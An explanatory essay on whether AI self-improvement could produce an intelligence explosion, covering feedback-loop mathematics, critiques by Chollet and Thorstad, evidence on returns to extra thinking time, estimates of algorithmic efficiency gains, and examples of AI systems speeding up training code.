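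In the forum discussion *rebooting the singularity*, one of Davidson's co-authors imagines duplicating Ava, a talented AI researcher. A company that hires more people gradually runs out of good candidates, whereas every copy of Ava is as good as the original and can retrain in another specialty. A critic agrees that the first few copies would be worth having, but thinks a company made up entirely of Avas would be a "groupthink factory". Both could be right, since the co-author is comparing Ava with the next available hire, while the critic is worried about the thousandth Ava. Trammell thinks AI teams are much less varied than human ones today, but expects that companies will eventually be able to make them more varied.

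Experiments are hard to divide too. Each step of a training run has to wait for the one before, so more chips let a company run more experiments at once but may not speed up any single one.

### How long each loop takes

The duration of these steps also matters for the feedback loop. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord defines the loop's generation time as the time one turn takes. He proves exactly how short it has to become for capability to reach infinity by a finite date.

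Let T₁ be the time the first loop takes, T₂ the time the second takes, and so on. Let ΔA₁, ΔA₂ and so on be the gains in capability from each loop. Capability becomes infinite in finite time if and only if both of these conditions hold:

T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite

ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows without limit

Each loop adds a finite amount of capability, so capability is still finite after any finite number of loops. Reaching infinite capability by some date therefore takes infinitely many loops before that date, which is possible only if their durations have a finite sum. The gains must also have an infinite sum, or capability would never exceed some finite level.

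If loops shorten too slowly, capability cannot become infinite in a finite time, however large the gain from each loop. Suppose the nth loop takes 1/n years and multiplies capability A by 2^A. Growth is then very fast, but A is finite at every date because the loop times add up to infinity. Now suppose the nth loop takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. The gains shrink with each loop, yet A becomes infinite after about a hundred years.

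Solomonoff's series of 2, 1, 1/2 and 1/4 years meets both conditions. But if no doubling could take less than a quarter of a year, perhaps because factories cannot deliver new chips sooner, the first five doublings would finish at 2, 3, 3.5, 3.75 and 4 years. After four years, when Solomonoff's series reaches infinity, computers would be 32 times as fast as at the start.

After that, speed rises sixteenfold every year, for a total gain of 512-fold by the end of year five. If the minimum doubling time is a week instead of three months, the gain is 256-fold by the end of year four, and about fifty-two more doublings would follow in year five, though some other limit would surely stop them. Any minimum rules out infinite speed, but the practical consequences depend on whether it is a week or a year.

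Ord thinks the loops in AI research very likely have some minimum length. They now range from decades, for a new way of printing chips, to months, for a better way of training models, to seconds, for a better scaffold. An AI could redesign its own scaffold repeatedly in a few minutes, but the improvements would probably run out unless the model inside it changed too. He suggests that progress might speed up while AI shortens the loops, continue at a fast but steady exponential rate once they are as short as possible, and finally level off.

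The theorem also changes what counts as evidence that AI capability is heading for infinity. Ord shows that if some measure of capability grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next, 30 per cent the month after, and so on, it would still be finite at every date. He suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times.

None of this makes rapid progress safe, as Ord stresses. Even a steady tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year.

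### Chollet on minds and their surroundings

François Chollet, the creator of the deep-learning library Keras, doubted the idea of an intelligence explosion in a 2017 essay. In a summary that Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet says that a brain is one part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. He writes that the environment currently limits our intelligence more than the brain does, and that most human intelligence is stored in civilisation. If he is right, improving the brain alone would achieve little. According to Mind Matters (2018), a news site about natural and artificial intelligence, he expected intelligence to keep growing linearly, as he thought other sciences had.

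Chollet complained that believers in an intelligence explosion treat intelligence as a superpower that gives its owner almost supernatural control over the environment. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017), Yudkowsky answered that this is a good description of a human from a chimpanzee's point of view, and that the civilisation of 2017 would have looked like magic to people in 1517.

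The comparison with chimpanzees is a fair reply, although culture also explains some of the difference between us and them. The comparison with 1517 supports Chollet's view more than Yudkowsky's, because human brains have hardly changed in the five centuries since, so nearly all of the progress came from accumulated knowledge, tools and institutions.

Yudkowsky also pointed out that programs had recently improved at Go with impressive speed, without anything like a self-improving AI. But a Go program can play millions of games inside a computer, so it never has to wait for results from the physical world. A program that designs drugs has no simulator as good, so Chollet's argument is much more convincing for drug design.

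Even if Chollet is right about where human intelligence is stored, AI may not face the same limit. AI systems already learn from civilisation's written records. If a large population of them kept its own records and taught its successors, it might begin to work like a civilisation, but much faster.

Another of Chollet's arguments relied on the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which implies that no problem-solving method beats every other when averaged over all possible problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that this is a trivial fact about random problems, where nothing can outperform brute force. A commenter in an online discussion of the essay, *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, similarly argued that the physical world does not behave randomly. The theorem therefore does not apply to problems that offer clues to guide the search for a solution.

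### Thorstad on diminishing returns

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) accepts for the sake of argument that AI could come close to human intelligence, but doubts that self-improvement would then quickly make it many times more intelligent than people. Defenders of the idea have to show that growth would keep accelerating through a long series of improvements, and he thinks the philosophers among them have not done so.

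Thorstad's main argument is that research gets harder as it proceeds, much as fishing in a pond gets harder once the easy fish have been caught. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. Research on computer chips became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with AI would not solve this, because the remaining problems are harder no matter who works on them.

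The growth condition already allows for ideas getting harder to find, and Eth and Davidson of Forethought argue that the feedback loop could overcome this. In Thorstad's own example, computer chips kept improving at nearly the same rate through that eighteenfold decline because companies kept spending more on research. A software loop would supply the additional researchers itself. Whether it would do so quickly enough is the unsettled question about r, which cannot be settled for AI from the history of drugs and chips.

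Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the hardware behind it. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reserve modelling, in which exponential growth in computation brought only linear gains in performance. He invites his opponents to name a measure of intelligence that has grown exponentially.

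Ord has an objection to Thorstad's argument, at least for chess. The usual measure of a player's strength, the Elo rating, is logarithmic, so each 400-point gain multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by ten. If a program's rating rises linearly, its odds of winning rise exponentially. This weakens Thorstad's argument but doesn't refute it, because nobody has shown which of the two scales better predicts how useful a system would be in AI research.

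In a paper announced in *rebooting the singularity*, Davidson and his co-author reply by separating a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one. They argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety and much easier to defend. Thorstad's case is strongest against the most extreme predictions, such as Chalmers's prediction of a machine as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Thorstad accepts that diminishing returns may not be a severe obstacle to research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge, so his case doesn't rule out several years of AI progress happening in one.

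## Does more thinking time produce better thinking?

Supporters of speed expect a faster mind to make up for whatever it lacks by taking more steps before a deadline, while critics expect this to work only for some problems. Engineers have measured the effect of extra thinking time in chess programs for decades and in language models more recently, so there is more data on this part of the dispute than on most others.

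A system can use extra steps in three main ways. It can write a longer chain of reasoning, splitting a problem into parts and possibly noticing its own mistakes. It can make many separate attempts, which may be divided among copies of the system, and keep one that passes a check. Or it can search for better answers than it would have given immediately, then train on those answers.

A longer chain of reasoning or another batch of attempts improves only the current answer. Training changes the weights, so the system gives the better answer straight away next time. Engineers often combine these methods. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on a puzzle contest for AI systems, describes programs that repeatedly revise an attempt in response to feedback.

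### A hundred attempts at one problem

Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt. The chance that a hundred attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent, so at least one succeeds 63 per cent of the time. Three hundred attempts raise this to 95 per cent. If the chance per attempt is one in a million, the model needs about three million attempts to reach 95 per cent, and if the chance is zero, more attempts don't help.

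The hundred attempts also leave the model's owner with a hundred answers, of which about one is right. If the answer is a formal proof, a proof checker can find the right one. Without a checker, the owner can choose the most common answer. This works if 30 per cent of the answers are right and the wrong ones are all different. But if 1 per cent are right and 5 per cent are the same wrong answer, the owner will probably choose the wrong one, and more attempts make that more likely.

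An imperfect checker has a similar problem. Suppose it accepts every right answer but also accepts 2 per cent of the wrong ones. From a hundred attempts it accepts about one right answer and two wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right only a third of the time. A million attempts would produce the same mixture, so the owner would need a better checker to improve it.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested repeated attempts on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults. The model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9 per cent of the faults with one attempt at each. With 250 attempts at each, at least one attempt succeeded for 56 per cent of the faults, more than the 43 per cent that the best system of the time fixed in a single attempt.

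If every fault had the same 15.9 per cent chance of being fixed on each attempt, 250 attempts would have fixed practically all of them. Even a fault with a 1 per cent chance would have been fixed 92 per cent of the time. Most of the 44 per cent that remained unfixed must therefore have had a chance below 1 per cent, and for some it may have been zero. These figures count a fault as fixed if any attempt passes the benchmark's own tests, and a programmer with a new fault may not have tests that good.

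### What a chess rating measures

Chess programs show how much a single system gains from thinking longer. On the Elo scale, *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012) puts an average club player at about 1,500 points, a national-level player above 2,000 and Garry Kasparov's highest rating at 2,851. If one player is rated D points above another, the stronger player's expected share of the points, with a draw counting as half, is

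expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

An Elo lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64 per cent, and a lead of 400 gives 91 per cent. The rating is a logarithm of the odds, as Ord pointed out in his objection to Thorstad.

The table gives the average gain for each doubling of thinking time or search, calculated from matches with three programs. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained a neural network that uses search to help choose moves. The Stockfish results come from *Useful data*, a collection of test results for Stockfish, a leading chess program. Obscuro plays Fog of War chess, in which players see only part of the board. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) reports 10,000 games for each doubling of Obscuro's thinking time.

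| Program and range | Points per doubling | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Braun's program, 100 to 1,000 searches per move | 141 | 2.3 |
| Braun's program, 1,000 to 10,000 | 57 | 1.4 |
| Braun's program, 10,000 to 100,000 | 41 | 1.3 |
| Stockfish, 10 to 80 seconds per game | 131 | 2.1 |
| Stockfish, 60 to 480 seconds per game | 73 | 1.5 |
| Obscuro, 1/16 to 1/2 second per move | 46 | 1.3 |
| Obscuro, 2 to 16 seconds per move | 16 | 1.1 |

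Whether thinking time has diminishing returns depends partly on whether we measure improvement in rating points or in odds of winning. Each extra second adds fewer rating points than the last, so improvement seems to level off when measured in ratings. But a player's odds double with every 120 points, so they grow faster than the thinking time when doubling that time adds more than 120 points, as it does at the start of Braun's and Stockfish's ranges.

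But the gain per doubling also shrinks on both scales, so the logarithm cannot explain all of the slowdown. To gain 400 points, a program needs about 45 times as much thinking at 73 points per doubling, and more than 800 times as much at 41. Part of the decline in Braun's figures may be because the two largest searches explored several lines at once, which can make a search less accurate. *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes*, which draws on more than 110,000 games, also found that the gain kept falling until the curve was almost flat.

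One reason is that a program that already plays almost perfectly has little to gain from more time, as a contributor to the forum thread *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo* points out. Two very strong programs will also draw most of their games, which hides differences between them. When Stockfish 17 played Stockfish 14 with a minute each, changing the set of openings cut its lead from 164 rating points to 72, while the share of paired games that ended level rose from 15 to 62 per cent.

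*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) covers a longer period, 1957 to 2019, and finds that each tenfold increase in computing power went with a gain of 242 points, or 73 per doubling. This figure includes the effect of better programs as well as faster hardware, but it is close to what we would expect from search alone. By one estimate, looking one move further ahead adds about 200 points. With ideal pruning, that takes about six times as much work, or a little over two and a half doublings, which gives about 78 points per doubling.

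### How much time a better player is worth

Extra time can't fully replace quality, because the multiple of a stronger chess program's time that a weaker one needs to match it grows as the stronger program gets more time. When Stockfish 17 has ten seconds for the game, the older Stockfish 14 needs about six times as long to play equally well. When Stockfish 17 has a minute, Stockfish 14 needs about sixteen times as long.

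Braun found something similar with a smaller network, trained on games the full one had played. The small network has about a thirteenth as many parameters (adjustable numbers). With 100,000 searches per move it was rated 2,873, while the full network with 1,000 searches was rated 2,925. That difference is within the margin of error, so a hundred times as many searches roughly made up for the network's smaller size. Each of its searches takes less arithmetic, so the small network did only about seven times as much in total.

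In an earlier experiment, another small network was 176 points behind its teacher when each had 25 searches, and 258 behind when each had 250. Braun concludes that deeper search increased the advantage the teacher got from its better judgement. A network with better judgement wastes fewer searches on unpromising lines. If this holds elsewhere, speed and quality multiply each other's effects, and a gain in speed helps most when a system is already good.

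Extra processors help less than extra time. In one-minute games, Stockfish gained 179 points when it ran on eight processor threads instead of one, and 218 when it ran on one thread for eight times as long. The threads share a single search, and some of their work overlaps.

### Chess players short of time

In standard tournament chess, each player has 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds per move and another 30 minutes after move 40. *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020) compared professionals' moves with an engine's and linked the differences to time pressure, among other causes.

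*Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022) found that professional chess players' faster decisions tended to be better. It counted a decision as good if the player chose the chess engine's best move, and measured a position's complexity by how many positions the engine had to search to reach a fixed depth.

These findings are compatible. A grandmaster plays the right move at once in a familiar position, but may think for twenty minutes about an unfamiliar one and still go wrong. Long thought is partly a sign of a difficult position, so the mistakes that follow it don't show that players would do better by hurrying. To measure the effect of time itself, an experimenter has to set how long the player thinks, as the engine tests do.

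### Search that changes the player

Google DeepMind (2017) announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, starting from random moves. It won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated a human champion. Later that year, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced AlphaZero, which used the same approach for chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

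Braun's program learns in the same way. For each position, the network gives every legal move a probability and estimates who will win. A search follows the likely moves, looks at the replies and returns most often to the lines that turn out well. Suppose the network gives a high probability to a move that wins a pawn, but the search finds a dangerous reply. The search will spend more of its visits on a safer move. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities are closer to the result of the search and its estimate of the winner is closer to how the game ended. The next search starts from the improved network.

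The program began with random weights and trained for two and a half days on eight graphics cards, at a rental cost of about $43. Braun estimates that it made a hundred billion searches in that time. Afterwards, the network had the following ratings:

| Searches per move | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 1,658 |
| 100 | 2,456 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 |

The first row shows how much the network had learned from the earlier searches. It can now play at 1,658 without looking ahead, which a network with random weights could not do. But a hundred searches still add about 800 points, so training preserved only part of what search can find. Improvement from the loop also levelled off. When Braun continued training with a larger network, the new network matched the old standard but did not clearly pass it.

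Training on search results can preserve mistakes too. In an earlier version, Braun cut games off at a maximum length and used a quick search to estimate who would have won. To save computation, the program also searched endings less deeply and left many of them out of its training. It therefore became bad at finishing games it was winning, so more games reached the limit and received unreliable labels. Training on these labels made its play even worse. At worst, about 30 per cent of games reached the limit. Braun added a full search at the cut-off and put the endings back into training. The program recovered, although other changes made at the same time may have helped.

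This method suits games because the rules determine the winner without any extra work, and even a game between two players moving at random produces a result to learn from. A program that writes proofs can use a proof checker in the same way, but random text will almost never contain a proof, so the program needs some ability before it has any successes to train on.

### One language model at several effort settings

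The effort settings of language models allow a similar test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for one model at six settings. ARC Prize, which Chollet co-founded, makes tests of abstract reasoning. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, all of which people can solve.

ARC Prize ran the model in two scaffolds. In the standard one, the model could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The other used OpenAI's tools to keep the model's earlier reasoning and condense long histories.

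| Effort | Score with notes only | Score with earlier reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With notes only, the score more than tripled between low and maximum effort, though most of that gain had already appeared at the high setting. Oddly, low effort did worse than none, and ARC Prize does not explain why. More effort also made the test cheaper. It cost about $26,000 at maximum effort and $50,000 with none, perhaps because a model that works out the rules sooner wastes fewer moves.

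When the model kept its earlier reasoning, it scored 96.7 per cent even at the lowest effort setting, so extra effort hardly mattered. Better memory therefore helped more than any amount of extra thinking. According to OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, a similar change roughly tripled the score of GPT-5.6 Sol, which then needed less thought for each action. In the standard scaffold, the model may have used much of its extra thinking to work out again what it had already discovered.

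Other tests show the same small gains near the top. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that moving the model from high to maximum effort left its score on ARC-AGI-1, an older puzzle set, at 97.5 per cent and increased its score on the harder ARC-AGI-2 from 88.3 to 90.4 per cent. On 120 public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, the model solved seven at maximum effort that it had missed at high, but missed three it had solved at high. Some of these differences are probably due to chance. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, OpenAI's figures imply that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51.9 at medium effort, compared with 53.6 at its best.

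The apparent size of a gain also depends on whether one looks at successes or failures. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (ARC Prize, 2024) reported that OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7 per cent with 6 attempts per puzzle and 87.5 per cent with 1,024, which took 172 times as much computation. The score rose by only 12 points, but the model failed about half as often. That might be worth the cost to a company that has to correct every failure by hand.

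### New abilities or quicker access to old ones

Companies teach models to reason partly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems with checkable answers, and training makes its successful responses more likely. Like training on search results, this uses many attempts to improve the model's first answer. Researchers disagree about whether it also lets the model solve problems it could not solve before.

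*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning. It counted a problem as solved if at least one of *k* attempts was right. With one attempt, the trained models did better, in one case by nearly 30 percentage points. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the "base" models, which had not had this training, caught up and then overtook them. On the Minerva set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

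Suppose, for example, that the base model has a 1 per cent chance of solving each of two problems, and training raises its chance on the first to 50 per cent but lowers its chance on the second to zero. With one attempt at each, the average success rate rises from 1 to 25 per cent. With 500 attempts at each, the base model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model can solve only the first.

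To check whether the base models were just guessing, Yue and colleagues read one base model's responses to 25 hard questions that it had rarely answered correctly, and found valid reasoning for 24 of them. They conclude that this kind of training mostly makes a model more likely to use reasoning it could already produce, and sometimes narrows the range of problems it can solve.

That is still a gain in quality, since a model that succeeds on its first attempt is far more useful than one that needs 500 attempts and a perfect checker. But if the pattern held everywhere, training a model on its own successes would never take it far beyond what its base model could do given many attempts. Yue and colleagues found that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger one's responses, did add new abilities. This helps weaker models catch up, but it requires a stronger model to learn from.

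The result may not hold for other models or training methods. The study used models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and the methods of early 2025, and Yue and colleagues think better exploration or longer interaction with an environment might do more. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum, which arranges practice problems in a helpful order, can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model. This is plausible because a model that never solves a hard problem has no successful attempts to learn from. Practice on easier problems could raise its chance of success from practically zero to 1 per cent, and further training could then build on those successes. I think the study is good evidence about the training it tested but weak evidence about the limits of reinforcement learning in general.

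### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

More thinking time rarely hurts a chess program, because the program keeps the best line it has found, but a language model given more time can replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) asked models questions such as how many fruits someone has if they have an apple and an orange. The answer was always two, but the questions also included irrelevant statements about probability or irrelevant pieces of code. Claude Opus 4 answered almost perfectly with no extended reasoning. As it reasoned for longer, its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 per cent with the probability statements and to about 80 per cent with the code. OpenAI's o3 was more resistant to these distractions, and with the code its accuracy rose as it reasoned for longer.

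Gema and colleagues compared reasoning of different lengths either by asking a model for more or less of it or by ranking five responses to each question by length. When questions included five distracting statements, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70 per cent for its shortest responses to 30 per cent for its longest, but there was no such fall when the researchers requested longer reasoning. R1's long responses may therefore have been long because the model was already confused. The results for Claude Opus 4 are stronger evidence that longer reasoning itself can do harm, because its accuracy fell when the researchers requested the extra length.

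Another task was to predict students' grades. Longer reasoning led some of the models to drop a sensible first guess and rely on details that had little to do with grades. A few worked examples largely corrected this, which suggests that the models lacked information about which details mattered and could not get it by thinking longer.

Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to find failures. On standard arithmetic tests, the same models stayed accurate however long they reasoned, so the results show that longer reasoning can hurt but give little evidence of how often it does. The effect also depends on training. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) reports that a model that answers questions about sound got much worse with longer reasoning until researchers rewarded it for reasoning well. Its accuracy then rose to 77.1 per cent, but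 it still did best with only 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning.

### Where time can replace quality

More thinking time can make up for lower quality when a system already has some chance of finding the answer and a reliable way to recognise it. Even then, the time needed rises steeply, and a better system usually gains at least as much from the extra time. Extra time achieves little when the chance of finding the answer is practically zero or nobody can tell a good answer from a bad one.

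The best remaining argument for speed is that a system can train on what it finds. A faster system can search more in a month, and if somebody trains its successor on the results, part of the gain in speed becomes a gain in quality. The strength of this argument depends on how many useful problems have solutions that can be checked as easily and reliably as the result of a board game.

In AI research, some ideas take much longer to test than others. A program can test in seconds whether a new routine gives the right output and runs faster, so a fast system can try thousands of versions. A new training method may need a full-scale run that lasts for weeks, so a system cannot make up for poor judgement by trying every idea.

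## Do better ideas make thinking faster and cheaper?

A better idea can let a system do the same work with less computation. AI engineers find such savings at several levels. The lowest is the kernel, a short program that carries out one operation on a chip, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. A faster kernel gives the same results sooner, both in training and when the model answers. A better network design, a better training method or cleaner data lets a company train an equally capable model with less computation.

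Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that researchers measure savings in training by effective compute, which is the computation a company uses multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If a new method makes training three times as efficient, 100 units of computation count as 300. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much computation to train as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, so its effective compute was higher.

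### How fast training gets cheaper

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which found that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. Two estimates from December 2025 are higher.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of ability. They then assumed a simple relationship:

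C = k ln F + b

C is a model's ability, F is the computation used to train it, k is how much ability increases with extra computation, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb, a company can reach the same ability with e^(Δb/k) times less computation. Comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way gave an average k of 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so reaching the same ability takes about six times less computation each year.

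The result depends heavily on k, which comes from only twelve models in three families. Estimating k from the Llama 2 family gives a fourfold gain per year, while Llama 3.1 gives a twentyfold gain. After also allowing for statistical error, Ho and colleagues put the yearly gain between 1-fold and 50-fold.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses a more direct method. For each of several levels of ability, it finds the models that reached that level with less training computation than any earlier one, and fits a line through them to estimate how fast the computation needed is falling. The median line falls by a factor of 16 a year, and a weighted average of the lines falls by a factor of about 60. The final estimate, which also takes other evidence into account, is a factor of 20, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

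Single models can distort these lines. At one level of ability, the computation required appears to fall 30,000-fold a year. Grok 3 reached that level first, using an enormous amount of computation, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with much less, though algorithms had not improved tenfold in that week. But the line is still steep without Grok 3, and removing other models one at a time does not change the general picture much.

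The estimates also differ because they measure different things. MIRI measures catch-up, or how quickly the computation needed to match an existing model falls. A company catching up can use distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of a larger model's abilities with 3 per cent of the training computation. Ho and colleagues left out models they knew were distilled.

Progress at the frontier matters more to the feedback loop than catch-up does, because a company that already has the best model cannot get a smarter one just by training a cheaper imitation of it. MIRI's figure is therefore better evidence of how soon other companies will have today's abilities than of how quickly a leading company could improve on them.

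*The least understood driver of AI progress*, which gives its author's views and not necessarily Epoch AI's, offers a best guess that training is becoming about ten times more efficient each year, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50 times. This estimate is meant to include reinforcement learning and other training after the main run, which most estimates measure poorly because companies publish little about it.

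### Cheaper to train and cheaper to run

A model that takes less computation to train may still cost more to use. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* compares two Qwen models released about seven and a half months apart. The newer one performed better and took about a tenth as much computation to train. Each token cost about the same, but the newer model wrote many more of them, so its answers were more expensive. The extra tokens also accounted for some of its advantage.

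The same post calculates that the price of a token from a model of fixed ability fell about eightyfold a year. It also cites a study that counted how many tokens models needed to reach a given test score and found that, on this measure, prices fell only five- to tenfold a year. After allowing for cheaper hardware and stronger competition, the study attributed about a threefold yearly fall to better algorithms. That is probably the best single estimate here of the savings from better ideas, although cheaper answers are not necessarily faster.

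### Savings that need larger computers

Some of the apparent progress in algorithms may come from larger training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models with and without various innovations. Most of these reduced the computation needed by less than half.

The largest gain came from replacing the LSTM, an older network design, with the transformer. A modern transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than an LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher level. People with larger computers therefore benefited more from the change.

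Gundlach and colleagues used this pattern to reconstruct progress up to 2023. At the scale of that year's large models, they could account for a gain of 3,360-fold over the LSTM:

- The switch to an early form of the transformer contributed 352-fold.
- A better balance between the size of the model and the amount of training data contributed 3.7-fold.
- Everything else they included contributed about 2.6-fold.

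*Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated that the transformer gave only a sevenfold gain, but noted that this could be too low if the transformer also made it easier to use more computation.

The reconstruction is uncertain because, as *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out, Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate their results to training runs about a hundred thousand times larger than any they tried. They also did not test improvements in data. The essay argues that better data probably explains much of the recent progress, since models improved over a year in which training runs grew little.

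The effect on r, the returns parameter for the feedback loop, is unclear. Some estimates of r assume that efficiency grows threefold a year, or about 1.6 doublings. If it grows tenfold instead, or 3.3 doublings, the same research effort produces about twice as many doublings, so r is about twice as high. But any of that growth that depends on larger training runs would disappear in a loop with fixed hardware.

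Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives another reason for caution. A University of Chicago team reviewed past work, ran some small tests and found that the largest advances had needed a lot of computation to develop and validate. An automated researcher with only a small computer might think of an advance as important as the transformer but have no way to find out how good it is.

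### AI systems that search for savings

AI systems already do some of this work. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a system that combines Gemini language models with programs that score the models' output. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how a person supplies instructions, a starting program and a way to score new versions. A language model then suggests changes, and the system runs and scores each version and stores the best correct ones in a database, from which the next round starts. The system also keeps some variety in the database so the search does not settle on one approach too early.

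According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaEvolve found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources. It also found a way to divide up the matrix multiplications used to train Gemini that made the kernel performing them 23 per cent faster on average than the experts' version. AlphaEvolve had no details of the hardware and learned what worked from the running times. Because it runs on Gemini, the faster kernel is a small case of a model speeding up the training of its successors.

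Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that by May 2026 Google had deployed such algorithms across critical parts of its infrastructure. Daily.dev's *AlphaEvolve*, a summary of that announcement, adds that the payments company Klarna used the system to train a transformer twice as fast. The companies chose to publish these results, which are therefore better evidence of what the method can do than of what it usually does.

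#### The NanoGPT contest

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model, about as good as the smallest GPT-2, in the shortest time. In early 2024, Andrej Karpathy's version took 45 minutes on eight H100 chips. *Recursive self-improvement*, by Metacritic Capital, quotes a history of the contest in which the time fell to 3 minutes by January 2025 and to 2 minutes 20 seconds by October, about nineteen times as fast as Karpathy's version. Contestants changed the network, the training method and the low-level code. The target and the hardware stayed the same, so the gains cannot have come from larger computers.

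*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) turned the contest's records into 19 tasks for AI agents. Each agent received the program behind one record and had to reproduce the improvement that people had made to set the next. The best agents of the time struggled, even with detailed hints.

#### Karpathy's autoresearch

In 2026, Karpathy gave an AI agent a similar problem without a known answer. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes the procedure, which he called autoresearch. The agent changes a training program, trains a tiny model for five minutes and checks a single measure of performance. It keeps the change if the measure improves and otherwise restores the old program.

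The agent tried about 700 changes and kept 20. Together these cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by 11 per cent, an average of a little over half a per cent each. With so many attempts, some changes could have passed by luck, but luck is less likely to explain the whole gain because the improvements also worked on a model with twice as many layers. At twelve runs an hour, 700 runs would take one machine about 58 hours, which fits Metacritic Capital's description of a three-day run better than some accounts' claim that it happened overnight.

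The agent found savings that Karpathy, an expert who had already worked on the program, had missed. It did not necessarily understand training better than he did. It could be wrong 97 per cent of the time and still find them, because each mistake took up only five minutes and the test caught it.

#### Anthropic's training task

*When AI builds itself* describes a test that Anthropic gives each new model. The model receives a program that trains a small AI model and has to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic says a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

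These figures are strong evidence that the models have improved at this kind of task, because every model started with the same program. They are much weaker evidence about real training. Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends on how much waste the starting program contains, and its engineers have presumably removed much of the waste from the programs they use every day. The comparison with a person also stops after eight hours, so it doesn't show how much faster a good engineer could make the program in a month.

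### Why a clear score helps

In each of these examples, people decided what counted as an improvement before the AI started work.

| Work | What the AI could change | What people fixed |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve's kernel | How to divide up the multiplication | The operation, correct results and running time as the score |
| NanoGPT tasks | The training program | The target performance and the hardware |
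| Autoresearch | The training program | Five minutes per run and one measure of performance |
| Anthropic's task | The training program | The correctness checks and running time as the score |

A clear score lets a computer judge every attempt without human help. The test also has to be quick. If each of autoresearch's 700 attempts had needed a two-week training run, one machine would have taken about 27 years to finish them.

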